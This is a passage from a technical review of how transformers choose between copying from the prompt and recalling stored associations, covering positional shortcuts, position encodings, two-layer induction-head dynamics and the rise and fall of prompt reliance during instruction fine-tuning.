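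The two methods give the same answer on all the training data but different answers when the two gaps have different lengths, as in "cat to Mary lamp sky tree cup road to". The fifth word is "sky", so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Kawata and colleagues count a model as generalizing if it answers correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within the maximum prompt length.

### How one gradient step stores both methods

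The model has a single attention layer and no separate feed-forward layer. The vector at each position joins three one-hot vectors (all zeros except for a single 1), which encode the position, the current word and the previous word. As in the earlier one-layer models, including the previous word in the input provides part of the induction head in advance.

Both matrices start at zero. Training takes one gradient step on the value matrix and then one on the key-query matrix, using new sequences. The second step is very large. The theorem requires the value learning rate $\eta_V$ to be at most of order 1, and its product with the key-query learning rate, $\eta_V\eta_{KQ}$, to be at least of order $(N/N_{\text{trg}})^3\log N$. After this step, nearly all the attention goes to the positions with the highest scores.

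The first step gives the value matrix a weak tendency to copy every word in the prompt, for the same reason as in the earlier first-step calculations. Each position also encodes the previous word, so the model can now copy "Mary" from either position 5 or position 6.

The second step raises the scores of those two positions. The gradient of the key-query matrix multiplies the vector at the last position by the vectors at the positions worth attending to. Write $p_t$ for the part of the vector that encodes position $t$, $e_w$ for $w$ as the current word and $\tilde e_w$ for $w$ as the previous word. With one trigger $w$ and one distance $\ell$, the main part of the result is

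$$W_{KQ}\;\propto\;\frac1T\,\big(p_T+e_w\big)\big(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3}+\tilde e_w\big)^\top .$$

Multiplying this out gives both methods. The product $p_T\,p_{\ell+2}^\top$ is the shortcut, which attends to position $\ell+2$ if the prompt ends at position $T$. The product $e_w\,\tilde e_w^\top$ is matching, which attends to the position whose previous word is $w$ if the last word is $w$. The answer doesn't appear, because it differs between sequences and averages out.

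Here the model learns both methods at the same time, because the same gradient step writes both associations into the same matrix with equal strength. In Chen and colleagues' task, by contrast, the stored answer leads early because it can use a faster route through the network.

### Why varied distances favour matching

The balance changes when the training data contain several distances. Each prompt length has its own positional entry, and only sequences of that length add to it. The matching entry for "to" is the same at every distance, so every sequence with that trigger adds to it. Up to a common factor, the scores are

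$$\text{positional}=\frac{q_\ell}{T(\ell)},\qquad \text{matching}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_{\ell'}\frac{q_{\ell'}}{T(\ell')},\qquad T(\ell)=2\ell+3.$$

Adding more triggers weakens matching but not the shortcut. Matching needs a separate entry for each trigger, and each trigger appears in only a fraction $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ of the sequences, while the shortcut works the same way for every trigger.

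For example, take two triggers and compare training at distance 3 only with training at distances 3 to 8 in equal proportions:

| Training distances | Length of test prompt | Positional score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 9 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8 | 9 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 3 to 8 | 19 | 0.009 | 0.038 |

The shortcut has twice the score of matching with a single distance, but matching has at least twice the score of the shortcut with six. Kawata and colleagues trained models in these two settings, with a vocabulary of 16 words, and found the same change in the learned matrices. The link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the links between triggers after training at distance 3, but weaker than them after training on the wider range.

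Greater task diversity also favours copying in Nguyen and Reddy's model, but it does so by slowing memorization. Here, varied distances divide the positional signal among more entries of the matrix without slowing anything down.

These scores leave out two other products in the expansion. One of them links the trigger word directly to the positions where answers appeared in training, regardless of the current prompt's length. This link is strongest for the shortest training distance, so it can cause a second kind of error, in which the model always copies from the leftmost of the training answer positions.

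### The max-sum ratio and its threshold

Kawata and colleagues summarize the distances in one number, the max-sum ratio:

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The numerator measures the strongest positional entry, and the denominator measures the matching signal before it is divided among the triggers. Using $1/\ell$ instead of $1/T(\ell)$ changes the result only by a constant factor. Short distances count for more because attention is uniform at first, so each word in a short prompt gets a larger share of attention and contributes more to the gradient.

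Their main theorem, which assumes unlimited data, gives two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The trained model generalizes if $R$ is below the lower threshold and fails on some sequences if $R$ is above the upper one.

When all distances in a range are equally likely, $R$ is easy to calculate:

| Training distances | Max-sum ratio $R$ |
|---|---|
| A single distance | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
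| 1 to 100 | 0.19 |
| 10 to 19 | 0.14 |

The ten distances from 10 to 19 give a lower ratio than the hundred distances from 1 to 100. A range that starts at 1 would need about 740 distances to match them, because its shortest prompts dominate the sum. (The proof requires distances of at least 4, so the ranges that start at 1 are only illustrations.)

The theorem shows how the threshold scales but not exactly where it is. With many triggers, the constants in the proof guarantee generalization when $R$ is below about $0.06/N_{\text{trg}}$ and failure when it is above about $6.5/N_{\text{trg}}$, which leaves a hundredfold gap. With fewer than 42 triggers, those constants don't guarantee failure even for a single distance. The simple comparison of scores suggests a switch near $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, but this is an estimate.

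The guarantee of failure is also narrow, because Kawata and colleagues prove it by constructing a prompt in which all the irrelevant words are the same word. The model then copies that word no matter which of them the shortcut directs attention to.

### Longer prompts or more distances

A training set can lower $R$ by including more distances or longer ones, but it needs far fewer distances if they are longer. With ten triggers and a goal of $R\le 1/10$, a uniform range starting at 1 would have to extend beyond 12,000, while one starting at 10 only has to reach 26. In general, the number of distances needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers if the range starts at 1, but only in proportion to it if the range starts near $N_{\text{trg}}$.

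However, the computation required for attention grows with the square of the prompt length. Kawata and colleagues therefore look for the distribution that minimizes the average of $\ell^2$ while keeping $R$ at or below $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The best distribution uses only the distances from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, with probabilities proportional to $\ell$. Each of these distances then has the same value of $q_\ell/\ell$, so no positional entry is stronger than the others.

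With ten triggers, this distribution has an average $\ell^2$ of 55, compared with 348 for the uniform range from 10 to 26. But this choice assumes the threshold is exactly $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, which the theorem doesn't establish, and it includes distances below 4, which the proof excludes. It also minimizes the average $\ell^2$ per training sequence without considering how many sequences the model needs.

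That number matters because variety makes the gradients noisier. In the version of the theorem for finite data, the same two thresholds exist, up to constants, if the training samples for the two steps satisfy

$$M_V\gtrsim\frac{N^5}{N_{\text{trg}}^2}\left(\frac{\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}\right)^2,\qquad M_{KQ}\gtrsim\frac{N^3}{N_{\text{trg}}^2}\Big(\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}\Big)^2,$$

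apart from logarithmic factors. For a uniform range of $K$ distances, $\big(\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}\big)^2$ is equal to $K$, so a wider range needs more sequences.

These bounds are far from tight. With 16 words, two triggers and distances from 3 to 8, they require about 38 million sequences for the value matrix, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Kawata and colleagues used 8,192 sequences in their experiment with those settings, and matching already dominated.

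More data can't replace variety in this task, since the theorem predicts failure at high $R$ even with unlimited data. The amount of data does matter in an earlier result on a similar choice. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analyse an attention layer that has to reproduce a target that mixes words partly by position and partly by content. The weights that minimize the training loss use position when there are few training examples relative to the embedding dimension, and content when there are more.

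A purely positional model makes errors in the task of Cui and colleagues, and enough data can expose them. In the training data of Kawata and colleagues, however, the shortcut is always right, so more examples of the same kind would provide no evidence against it.

### From two steps to ordinary training

Kawata and colleagues first tested the theory on the one-layer model with two gradient steps, using ranges of distances between 3 and 15. They kept the total length of each test prompt within the trained range but moved the first trigger, which made the two gaps unequal. Accuracy tended to rise as the range widened. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range to generalize, as the theorem predicts.

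The errors also had the predicted form. When the range was narrow, the models often copied the word at the middle position, where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal. Copying from the middle and leftmost positions both became less common as the longest training distance increased. The test doesn't follow the theorem exactly, because the learning rate for the value matrix was 1,000, while the proof needs a rate of order 1 so that predictions stay almost uniform after the first step.

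In a second experiment, closer to ordinary practice, Kawata and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and separate key and query matrices, updating all the weights together with the AdamW optimizer. The input no longer included the previous word, so the model also had to learn that part of the induction head. There was one trigger, and distances ranged from 4 to as much as 40. Wider ranges again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both kinds of positional error, but more gradually than in the one-layer model.

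These runs ended once accuracy on new sequences with equal gaps passed 90%. The experiment therefore tests which method the model learns first, but not whether a model that starts with the shortcut would later switch to matching, or the other way round.

In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained larger, eight-layer models for a fixed 40,000 steps. They trained the models to copy ten tokens after a delay filled with random tokens, then tested them on delays absent from training. Training on delays up to 50 instead of up to 5 improved accuracy at unseen delays, but less than proportionally to the increase in range.

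The max-sum ratio also falls slowly when a range starting near zero is widened. It is 0.44 for distances 1 to 5 and 0.22 for distances 1 to 50, so a tenfold wider range only halves it. But the comparison is loose, because Nevermann and Gros's models don't encode absolute positions the way Kawata and colleagues' models do.

### How position is encoded

The theory's most consequential simplification is probably its one-hot encoding of position. Under this encoding, "from 9, look at 5" and "from 11, look at 6" are unrelated facts, even though both follow the rule "look halfway back", so varied distances dilute the shortcut. If an encoding let the model express the rule directly, every training sequence would strengthen it, and variety might not help matching at all. Kawata and colleagues leave other encodings, including relative ones, for future work.

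Experiments confirm that the position encoding makes a large difference. When Nevermann and Gros trained on delays from 15 to 25, all their models were accurate within that range. Outside it, the models with rotary encoding (RoPE), the standard method in large language models, did worst. The best models had no explicit position encoding and could infer order only because each token attends to earlier ones. This advantage disappeared in small models, some of which couldn't learn the task without an explicit encoding.

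A suitable position encoding can also make a positional rule generalize. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave every token a row and a column, with each line break starting a new row. When a model copies a line onto the next one, each copied token has the same column as its source. A one-layer model with this encoding learned to copy binary strings of up to 100 tokens and copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. Without this encoding, the distance between a copied token and its source depends on the string's length. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer whose encoding depends only on relative positions can't copy every binary string of up to five tokens.

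### When matching is the mistake

In Kawata and colleagues' task, matching never fails, because the trigger appears exactly once before the end of the prompt and the irrelevant words are never triggers. In real text, words often repeat, so a model may match the wrong earlier occurrence.

Wen and colleagues tested this on language models current in mid-2026. They built strings of 1,000 tokens by repeating a short block and randomly changing some of the tokens, then asked the models to copy the strings exactly. The models copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were left intact. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models use both position and matching, and that repeated passages cause errors in the matching.

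They found that training data also affect whether a model remembers a position or matches a word. Small transformers trained on uniformly random binary strings copied new strings of that kind perfectly but did poorly on more repetitive strings, in which one symbol was much more common. After training on these uneven strings, they copied both kinds almost perfectly, though only up to the lengths they had trained on. Matching is therefore the general method in one task but a shortcut in another. In both tasks, the model generalized better after training on data that separated the two methods more clearly.

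More varied data don't always help. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study models that decide whether two points in a network are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this for networks with a diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between two points) of up to $3^L$. Models learn a general algorithm from training examples within that limit, but learn a crude rule based on how many links each point has from examples with larger diameters. Removing these examples made the models learn the exact algorithm.

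### What a single step leaves out

The theorem of Kawata and colleagues describes a model after one training step on each matrix. With further training, the loss would barely favor either method, since both give the right answer on every training sequence. Once attention reaches the right position by either method, the remaining gradient is small. An early advantage could therefore last, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

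*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) follows a simpler attention layer through many training steps. Its value matrix is fixed, and a single trainable vector serves as both key and query. Most of the training time passes before that vector starts to point in a useful direction, after which it converges quickly. Adding positional information can shorten this early phase, even when the target depends only on content. But the loss can have several local minima, and gradient descent doesn't always separate position from content.

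The guarantee also covers only training data with equal gaps. Unequal gaps in some sequences should weaken the shortcut, because it would make errors during training and each prompt length would correspond to several answer positions instead of one. Natural text rarely has a fixed relation between the length of a passage and the position of the word to copy, so this task favors the shortcut more than natural text does. A model is more likely to learn to rely on position from data with a rigid format, such as forms, tables or prompts generated from a template.

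## Two attention layers: which one-layer predictions still hold

The one-layer theories build in part of the induction head by joining each word to the word before it or each label to its item. A two-layer model has to learn that part itself, and it has more weights that copying and memorizing might share. Many of the one-layer results still hold with two layers, but the assumption that copying and memorizing develop in separate parts of the network often fails.

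### Reducing two layers to a few numbers

Nguyen and Reddy described attention with two numbers and assumed that the rest mattered little. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (July 2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues derive a similar reduction for models with several layers. They prove that, under certain conditions, the weights have an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient descent never leaves once it is inside.

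The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the vocabulary consists of associated pairs, such as "Ada" with "Lovelace" and "Alan" with "Turing", and swapping any two pairs throughout the training data would not change its statistics. If the weights also treat all pairs alike, the average gradient does too, so the weights still treat all pairs alike after every later step.

In a matrix with this property, the link between two words can depend only on whether they are the same word, partners or unrelated. That leaves three numbers, one for each case, and the third drops out if the word vectors average to zero. The matrix can then only keep a word or replace it with its partner. By a similar argument, when the relevant words come in pairs, attention can use position only to select the current place or the one before it.

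With two layers and one attention head in each, these operations combine into 28 directions. Four belong to the first layer's key-query matrix and eight to the output matrix. The other 16 belong to the second layer's key-query matrix, which can also use what the first head retrieved. In the model that Musat and colleagues tested, these three matrices contain about 49,000 weights.

Three of the theorem's conditions concern the data. The associations must be interchangeable, each pair must appear at a random distance from the others, and rare words must get new random vectors in every sequence so the model can't memorize them. The other three concern the model. Word and position vectors are perpendicular, a single matrix replaces the separate key and query matrices, and the value matrices stay fixed throughout training.

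These conditions exclude several things that mattered in earlier sections. Common words have to be equally frequent, so they can't follow a Zipf distribution. The random distances rule out the positional shortcut that Kawata and colleagues studied. The value matrices, which changed first in the one-layer calculations, are fixed here, although the output matrix takes over part of their role.

The theorem also doesn't show that training approaches the manifold from outside, and random initial weights almost never lie on it. In the experiments, the weights became more closely aligned with it as training went on. Only four of the 28 directions grew appreciably, and each has a counterpart in the one-layer models:

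| Coordinate | What it measures | Counterpart with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | How strongly the first layer attends to the previous word | Built into the input |
| $\beta$ | How strongly the second layer matches the current word with those stored previous words | Key-query matrix |
| $\gamma$ | How strongly the output copies the word that the second layer retrieves | Value matrix |
| $\delta$ | How strongly the output favours the current word's usual partner | Feed-forward layer |

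### How rare words protect in-context learning

Three statistics describe the training data. A word is rare with probability $f_r$, and rare words have no stored partner. For a common word, the right answer differs from the usual partner with probability $f_v$, as when a text about number theory mentions Alan Baker instead of Alan Turing. The pair that contains the answer appears $b$ times in the prompt.

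Musat and colleagues prove that once the stored associations are strong, the gradient for the induction head is approximately

$$\nabla_{\text{ICL}}L(\text{with memory})\approx\big(f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\big)\,\nabla_{\text{ICL}}L(\text{without memory}).$$

The factor in brackets is the share of queries that memory gets wrong. On the remaining queries the loss is already close to zero, so they provide almost no gradient for copying. If the factor applied throughout training, it would lengthen the time that ICL needs as follows:

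| Rare words ($f_r$) | Common words with an unusual partner ($f_v$) | Gradient left for ICL | Training time for ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.1 times as long |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ICL never develops |

Nguyen and Reddy's equations contain the same effect, but the error of their memorizing network falls towards zero, so memorization can prevent ICL permanently. Here, rare words and unusual partners keep the error above zero, so memorization delays ICL but prevents it only if every query is a common word with its usual partner.

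The formula probably exaggerates the delay when $f_v$ is above zero. It assumes memory gives the usual partner a probability of 1, but training wouldn't push the probability that high when the usual partner is sometimes wrong. If the usual partner is right 80% of the time, memory should assign it a probability near 0.8, which leaves some gradient even on the ordinary queries. The factor in the fourth row of the table would be roughly 0.42 instead of 0.28.

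Repetition has the opposite effect. When irrelevant pairs greatly outnumber the relevant one, the gradient for ICL is proportional to $b$, because each copy of the relevant pair adds the same evidence and the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average. This is a derivation of the burstiness effect in the first Omniglot experiments.

### A test with four trainable directions

Musat and colleagues tested the reduction on a two-layer model with a width of 128, a vocabulary of 16 common and 64 rare words, and prompts of four word pairs followed by a query. Words were rare 90% of the time, and common words always had their usual partner. They trained the model for 250 steps. In a second run, they reset every weight outside the four directions to zero after each step. ICL and IWL developed in much the same way in both runs, though this comparison used only one random seed.

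The stored associations levelled off well before the induction head had developed much, even though the model could use them to answer only about a tenth of the queries. As with the generic token in Chen and colleagues' task, the model first learned what it could predict directly from the last word. This order is only an observation for the two-layer model, because the theorem covers only what happens after the associations are learned.

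This run is a weak test of the gradient formula. With 90% rare words, memory reduces the gradient for ICL by only a tenth, so most of the delay must have another cause, probably that the induction head's three parts depend on one another. For example, while $\gamma$ is zero, neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ has any gradient, just as the key-query matrix has none in a one-layer model whose value matrix is zero.

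Removing parts of the trained model supports this:

| Directions kept | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $\delta$ only | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Any two of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | at most 0.05 | at most 0.06 |

The IWL column also shows that a model can score poorly on a test even when its weights store the right answers. The complete model scores only 0.22, but its stored associations alone score 0.99. When the right answer isn't in the prompt, the induction head copies an irrelevant word strongly enough to override the correct stored association. Nguyen and Reddy predicted the same kind of error for one-layer models.

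Reddy described a similar picture earlier in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2024). In a small attention-only network, an induction head appeared abruptly and then competed with IWL, and a two-parameter model of the head reproduced how the outcome depended on the data. Reddy attributed the abruptness to three nested logits that the network learns in sequence. Musat and colleagues go further by deriving the possible directions from symmetry, but their theorem yields 28, which they narrow to four only by experiment.

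### A stored position first, then a plateau

In *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), Wang, Yu and colleagues prove the order in which a two-layer model with only six trainable parameters learns the two parts of its target. The model's inputs are sequences of random numbers instead of words.

The first part is a simple "4-gram" that repeats the third number from the end, whereas a 4-gram rule normally predicts a word from the three before it. The second part is an in-context 2-gram. Like a soft induction head, it looks for earlier numbers that match the last one and averages the numbers that followed them. Both parts take their answer from the prompt, so the 4-gram isn't IWL as defined here. The 4-gram stores a position, like the shortcut of Kawata and colleagues.

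The model's first layer can attend only by position. Its second layer has two heads, one that uses only position and one that uses only matching. Wang and colleagues train the first layer alone and then the second layer alone. During the second stage, training passes through four phases:

1. **Partial learning:** the model quickly learns most of the positional rule but almost nothing about matching.
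2. **Plateau:** the error on the matching part hardly changes for a long time.
3. **Emergence:** the model learns to match within a short time.
4. **Convergence:** the remaining errors on both parts shrink towards zero.

The plateau arises because the matching score multiplies two trainable numbers, a key weight $k$ and a query weight $q$. Both start at a small value $\sigma$. The gradient of each is proportional to the other, so early in the second stage

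$$\frac{dk}{dt}\approx r\,q,\qquad\frac{dq}{dt}\approx r\,k,\qquad r\approx\frac{s}{(1+a)^2L},$$

where $L$ is the prompt length, $s$ is how sharply the target matches, and $a$ is the weight of the positional part relative to the matching part. Both numbers then grow like $\sigma e^{rt}$, and the plateau lasts for a time of order

$$\frac{(1+a)^2L}{s}\,\log\frac1\sigma.$$

The positional score is a single trainable number, so its growth doesn't depend on another weight growing too. This difference produces the logarithm, which doubles if the initial weights are 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The factor $(1+a)^2$ comes from how the target mixes the positional and matching parts. If the positional part has three times the weight of the matching part instead of equal weight, the plateau lasts four times as long.

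The plateau also grows in proportion to the prompt length, as the time to acquire ICL does in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer model. But many simplified models, including theirs, represent matching by one number or one merged matrix. If a single number replaced the product $kq$ here, its gradient would have its full size from the start, so matching would improve steadily, though still slowly in long prompts. Theories with a merged matrix may therefore underestimate how long an ordinary transformer takes to acquire ICL.

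The delay doesn't require competition either, since the two parts of the target have separate attention heads. The model can learn a simple stored rule first because it is easier, even if learning it doesn't interfere with ICL.

In simulations with 40 numbers per prompt, Wang and colleagues observed the four phases both when the numbers were drawn from a bell curve and when they were always $+1$ or $-1$. When each input was a vector with 100 components, plain gradient descent stayed on the plateau until the end of the run. The Adam optimizer got past it, but only after several smaller plateaus.

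When an ordinary two-layer transformer was trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with both layers updated together, the position weights grew first. The key and query weights grew slowly and then much faster, and the loss fell from its plateau as they sped up. This supports the predicted difference in speed, but we can't tell from the size of the weights whether the model had switched from stored word patterns to an induction head.

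### One boundary set by speed and another by capacity

In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, the number of stored facts determined the outcome. Gibson and colleagues (April 2026) vary that number in a two-layer transformer with a feed-forward network after each attention layer. They train it on sequences of states from $K$ Markov chains, each with ten states and a fixed table of probabilities for moving between states.

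A model can predict the next state by counting which states followed earlier occurrences of the current one in the prompt. An induction head does this, and it works for any chain. The model can also identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the prompt and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. Gibson and colleagues call this memorizing, but it isn't purely IWL, because the model must use the rest of the prompt to identify the chain.

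Recognition has an advantage on short prompts because picking one of 64 known chains takes only six bits of information, while estimating a table with 90 free probabilities takes many observations. Each method also has a cruder version that uses how often each state occurs but not the order of the states.

For nearly every $K$, the model first learns the crude counting method, a simple form of ICL. This method needs only uniform attention, so the model can use it before the attention weights are trained. A single stored rule would help little when there are many chains, because averaging many random tables makes all next states about equally likely. The order is therefore the reverse of what Musat and colleagues observed, although in both tasks the model starts with a method that needs no trained attention.

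What happens next depends on the number of chains:

| Number of chains ($K$) | After the crude counting method |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The model memorizes and never forms an induction head |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | The model forms an induction head and later replaces it by memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 | The model keeps the induction head |

The lower boundary behaves much like the threshold $K^*$ in the one-layer theory. The time to form an induction head doesn't depend on $K$, while memorizing takes longer as $K$ grows. At $K=94$, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models that differed only in random seed. Each model either formed an induction head early or hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps.

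The researchers used two interventions to test whether speed sets this boundary. When they slowed only the learning of attention to the previous state, the boundary roughly doubled. When they gave the second feed-forward network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorizing, the boundary rose about tenfold. The first result is cleaner evidence because that intervention left the model's architecture and inputs unchanged. With the second intervention, the model also no longer had to recognize the chain, so memorizing became easier as well as faster.

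The effect of prompt length changes slightly from one layer to two. For models trained to predict only the final state, Gibson and colleagues derive a formation time proportional to $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the sequence length. Going from 256 states to 512 would multiply this time by about 1.8, compared with 2 in the one-layer theory. Transformers trained with simple gradient descent and relative positions followed this formula. Gibson and colleagues note that more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory leaves out.

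ICL also starts from an incidental signal in both theories. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, a slight majority of one label in the prompt starts the copying. In a typical Markov chain, the next state is slightly more likely to be the one just before the current state, which slightly pushes the first layer towards attending to the previous state. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state, the first layer's attention weight grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it. It then grew only through its connection to the matching weight in the second layer.

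The upper boundary has a different cause. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that can only recognize chains. It averages information about neighbouring states into one vector, which a feed-forward network turns into predictions. The number of chains the model could usefully store grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector, up to about 100 components. Removing a hidden layer from this final network reduced that number by a factor of ten, while making the first network deeper had almost no effect. The limit therefore seems to come more from retrieving the right probabilities than from recognizing the chain.

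The evidence for this boundary in the full transformer is less direct, because the loss was still falling slowly when training ended. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the induction head lasted at different values of $K$ and fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a $K$ of about 7,000. The share of chains that the model memorizes gives a second estimate of about 5,000. Both are extrapolations, and a lifetime that grows very quickly but stays finite could look similar.

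So speed decides whether an induction head appears, but not which method the model uses at the end of a long run. Between the two boundaries, ICL develops first, but memorizing later replaces it because memorizing reaches a lower loss. Above the second boundary, ICL lasts because the model lacks the capacity to do better by memorizing.

This doesn't contradict Nguyen and Reddy's finding that capacity didn't matter in their model. A label in their task takes one bit to store, while a chain has 90 free probabilities, so a network of similar size could store far fewer chains than labels.

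### When copying and memorizing share a layer

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower boundary by treating the prediction as a weighted average of two methods. Training shifts weight towards whichever method currently gives the right answer a higher probability. A method with a tenth of the weight has its gradient multiplied by one tenth, so a small early lead can grow into a permanent one. Gibson and colleagues assume that each method has its own parameters, as do Nguyen and Reddy in their sum of two logits and Chan, Chen and colleagues in their gate.

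The assumption is only partly true of Gibson and colleagues' transformer. The first layer attends to the previous state in both the induction head and the full memorizing method. When the model switches from induction to memorizing, attention changes mainly in the second layer, which stops selecting matches and instead averages over the whole prompt.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the loss of in-context learning in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They trained it on 12,800 Omniglot characters with fixed labels. Each prompt showed two labeled drawings and then a third for the model to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third.

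ICL developed and then faded, but ordinary IWL did not replace it. Accuracy on prompts without the right label barely rose above chance. The final model gave the right answer only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, though it could be next to the wrong drawing. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), because the association between character and label comes from the weights but the model can only select a label that the prompt contains.

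Swapping the labels in a prompt distinguishes the two methods. Suppose character X had label 24 during training and Y had label 25, but a prompt swaps them. When asked about X, a model using ICL will answer 25, and one using CIWL will answer 24. In the experiment, the answers shifted gradually from the label each character had in the prompt to the one it had during training, between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

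The second layer hardly changed during this shift. While the model used ICL, each first-layer head attended to the previous token, so the position of a label also carried information about the drawing before it. The second layer found the drawing that resembled the query and copied its label. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own position instead, so the label's position carried only the label. The second layer then matched the query to a label using associations stored in the weights, and copied that label in the same way.

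Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping layers between checkpoints from the same run. Replacing an earlier checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training made little difference to its behaviour, except in checkpoints from the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at any point stopped the shift from ICL to CIWL.

ICL can develop more easily when another method that shares its second layer can also solve the task. When Singh and colleagues gave the characters new random labels in every prompt, so that only ICL could work, the model stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly once they supplied the second layer and output weights from the end of the standard run.

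Those borrowed weights came from a model that had once used ICL, which might explain why they helped. To check this, the researchers trained another model only on prompts where CIWL works and ICL doesn't. Its second layer also enabled ICL, but only if they took it when the model had seen between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Before that, the layer hadn't learned enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialized.

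The two methods also compete, because a first-layer head can't attend fully to both the previous token and the current token. When Singh and colleagues switched models from CIWL-only data to the standard data, ICL still appeared for a while if the switch came early, but it never appeared if CIWL had already fully formed.

In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, memorizing can only slow copying, so copying develops fastest when memorizing is impossible. Singh and colleagues found the opposite in their comparison. Two differences between the models probably explain this. The one-layer model receives each item already joined to its label, so it has fewer parts to learn before copying becomes useful. It also has a feed-forward network for memorizing, while the attention-only transformer must use the same attention heads for memorizing and copying. The assumption of independent circuits is therefore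 more plausible for models with a direct route from the last word to the output than for models that memorize through attention.

Different induction heads can share parts too. In a three-layer model, an induction head can form from any two layers, and Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights determine which two. The two versions that start in the first layer share its attention to the previous word and help each other form, while both compete with the version built from the second and third layers. A large initial weight outside a version could also help it form, apparently because that weight hindered a competing version.

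To represent both effects, Singh and colleagues propose a loss with four trainable vectors:

$$L=\Big(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\Big)\,\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\kappa\,\|a\otimes d\|^2.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every component of one vector by every component of the next, and the stars mark the values to learn. The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in ICL, and $d$ stands for its role in CIWL. Both methods use $b$ and $c$. The term with $\kappa$ penalizes having $a$ and $d$ at once. Singh and colleagues give $d$ more components than $a$, which makes $d$ slower to learn.

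In simulations, $a$, $b$ and $c$ develop first. The first bracket then equals $\mu$ instead of zero, so the loss can still fall if $d$ improves. As $d$ develops, the penalty pushes $a$ back to zero and ICL fades. If $\mu$ is zero, perfect copying already brings the product to zero and ICL lasts. Singh and colleagues chose this loss to reproduce what they had seen, so a better test is its new prediction that ICL should last if copying is as accurate as recall.

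One test of this used the same drawing of a character in the prompt and in the query, instead of two different ones. The labels remained fixed, so the model could still memorize them. ICL then lasted in the two-layer model. This supports the earlier suggestion that ICL faded on Omniglot without weight decay because comparing two different drawings is less reliable than recalling a label. In a 12-layer model with feed-forward layers, ICL also showed no sign of fading with identical drawings. That result is less conclusive, because with different drawings ICL had only partly faded by the end of the run.

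## Fine-tuning on mixed data: why reliance on the prompt rises and then falls

Most of the models so far learned ICL and IWL from scratch. A large language model already has both abilities after pretraining, and later training changes the balance between them. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked this balance during instruction fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. Many of the instructions come with a passage or a table, so the model should learn to rely more on its prompt. It did at first, but relied on the prompt less as training continued. They call this context-parametric inversion, where "parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the weights.

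The decline resembles the transience of ICL in models trained from scratch, but here the model starts with both the stored facts and the ability to copy.

### How far reliance rose and fell

To measure reliance on the prompt, Goyal and colleagues wrote prompts that contradict what the model knows and checked which answer appeared in its output. They used three main sets of conflicts:

- **Biographies:** 500 life stories of real people with names or achievements swapped, such as one in which Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa.
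- **World facts:** 400 questions about invented events, such as an earthquake in 2030 after which Afghanistan moves its capital to Herat.
- **Quotes:** instructions to give a familiar saying a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

The researchers fine-tuned three open models with about seven billion weights each (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data.

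When Llama2-7B trained on TULU, its accuracy on the world facts rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. Its accuracy on the quotes rose from 40% to 70% before falling. In the run that Goyal and colleagues use to introduce the effect, reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, losing most of the gain but staying slightly above its starting level.

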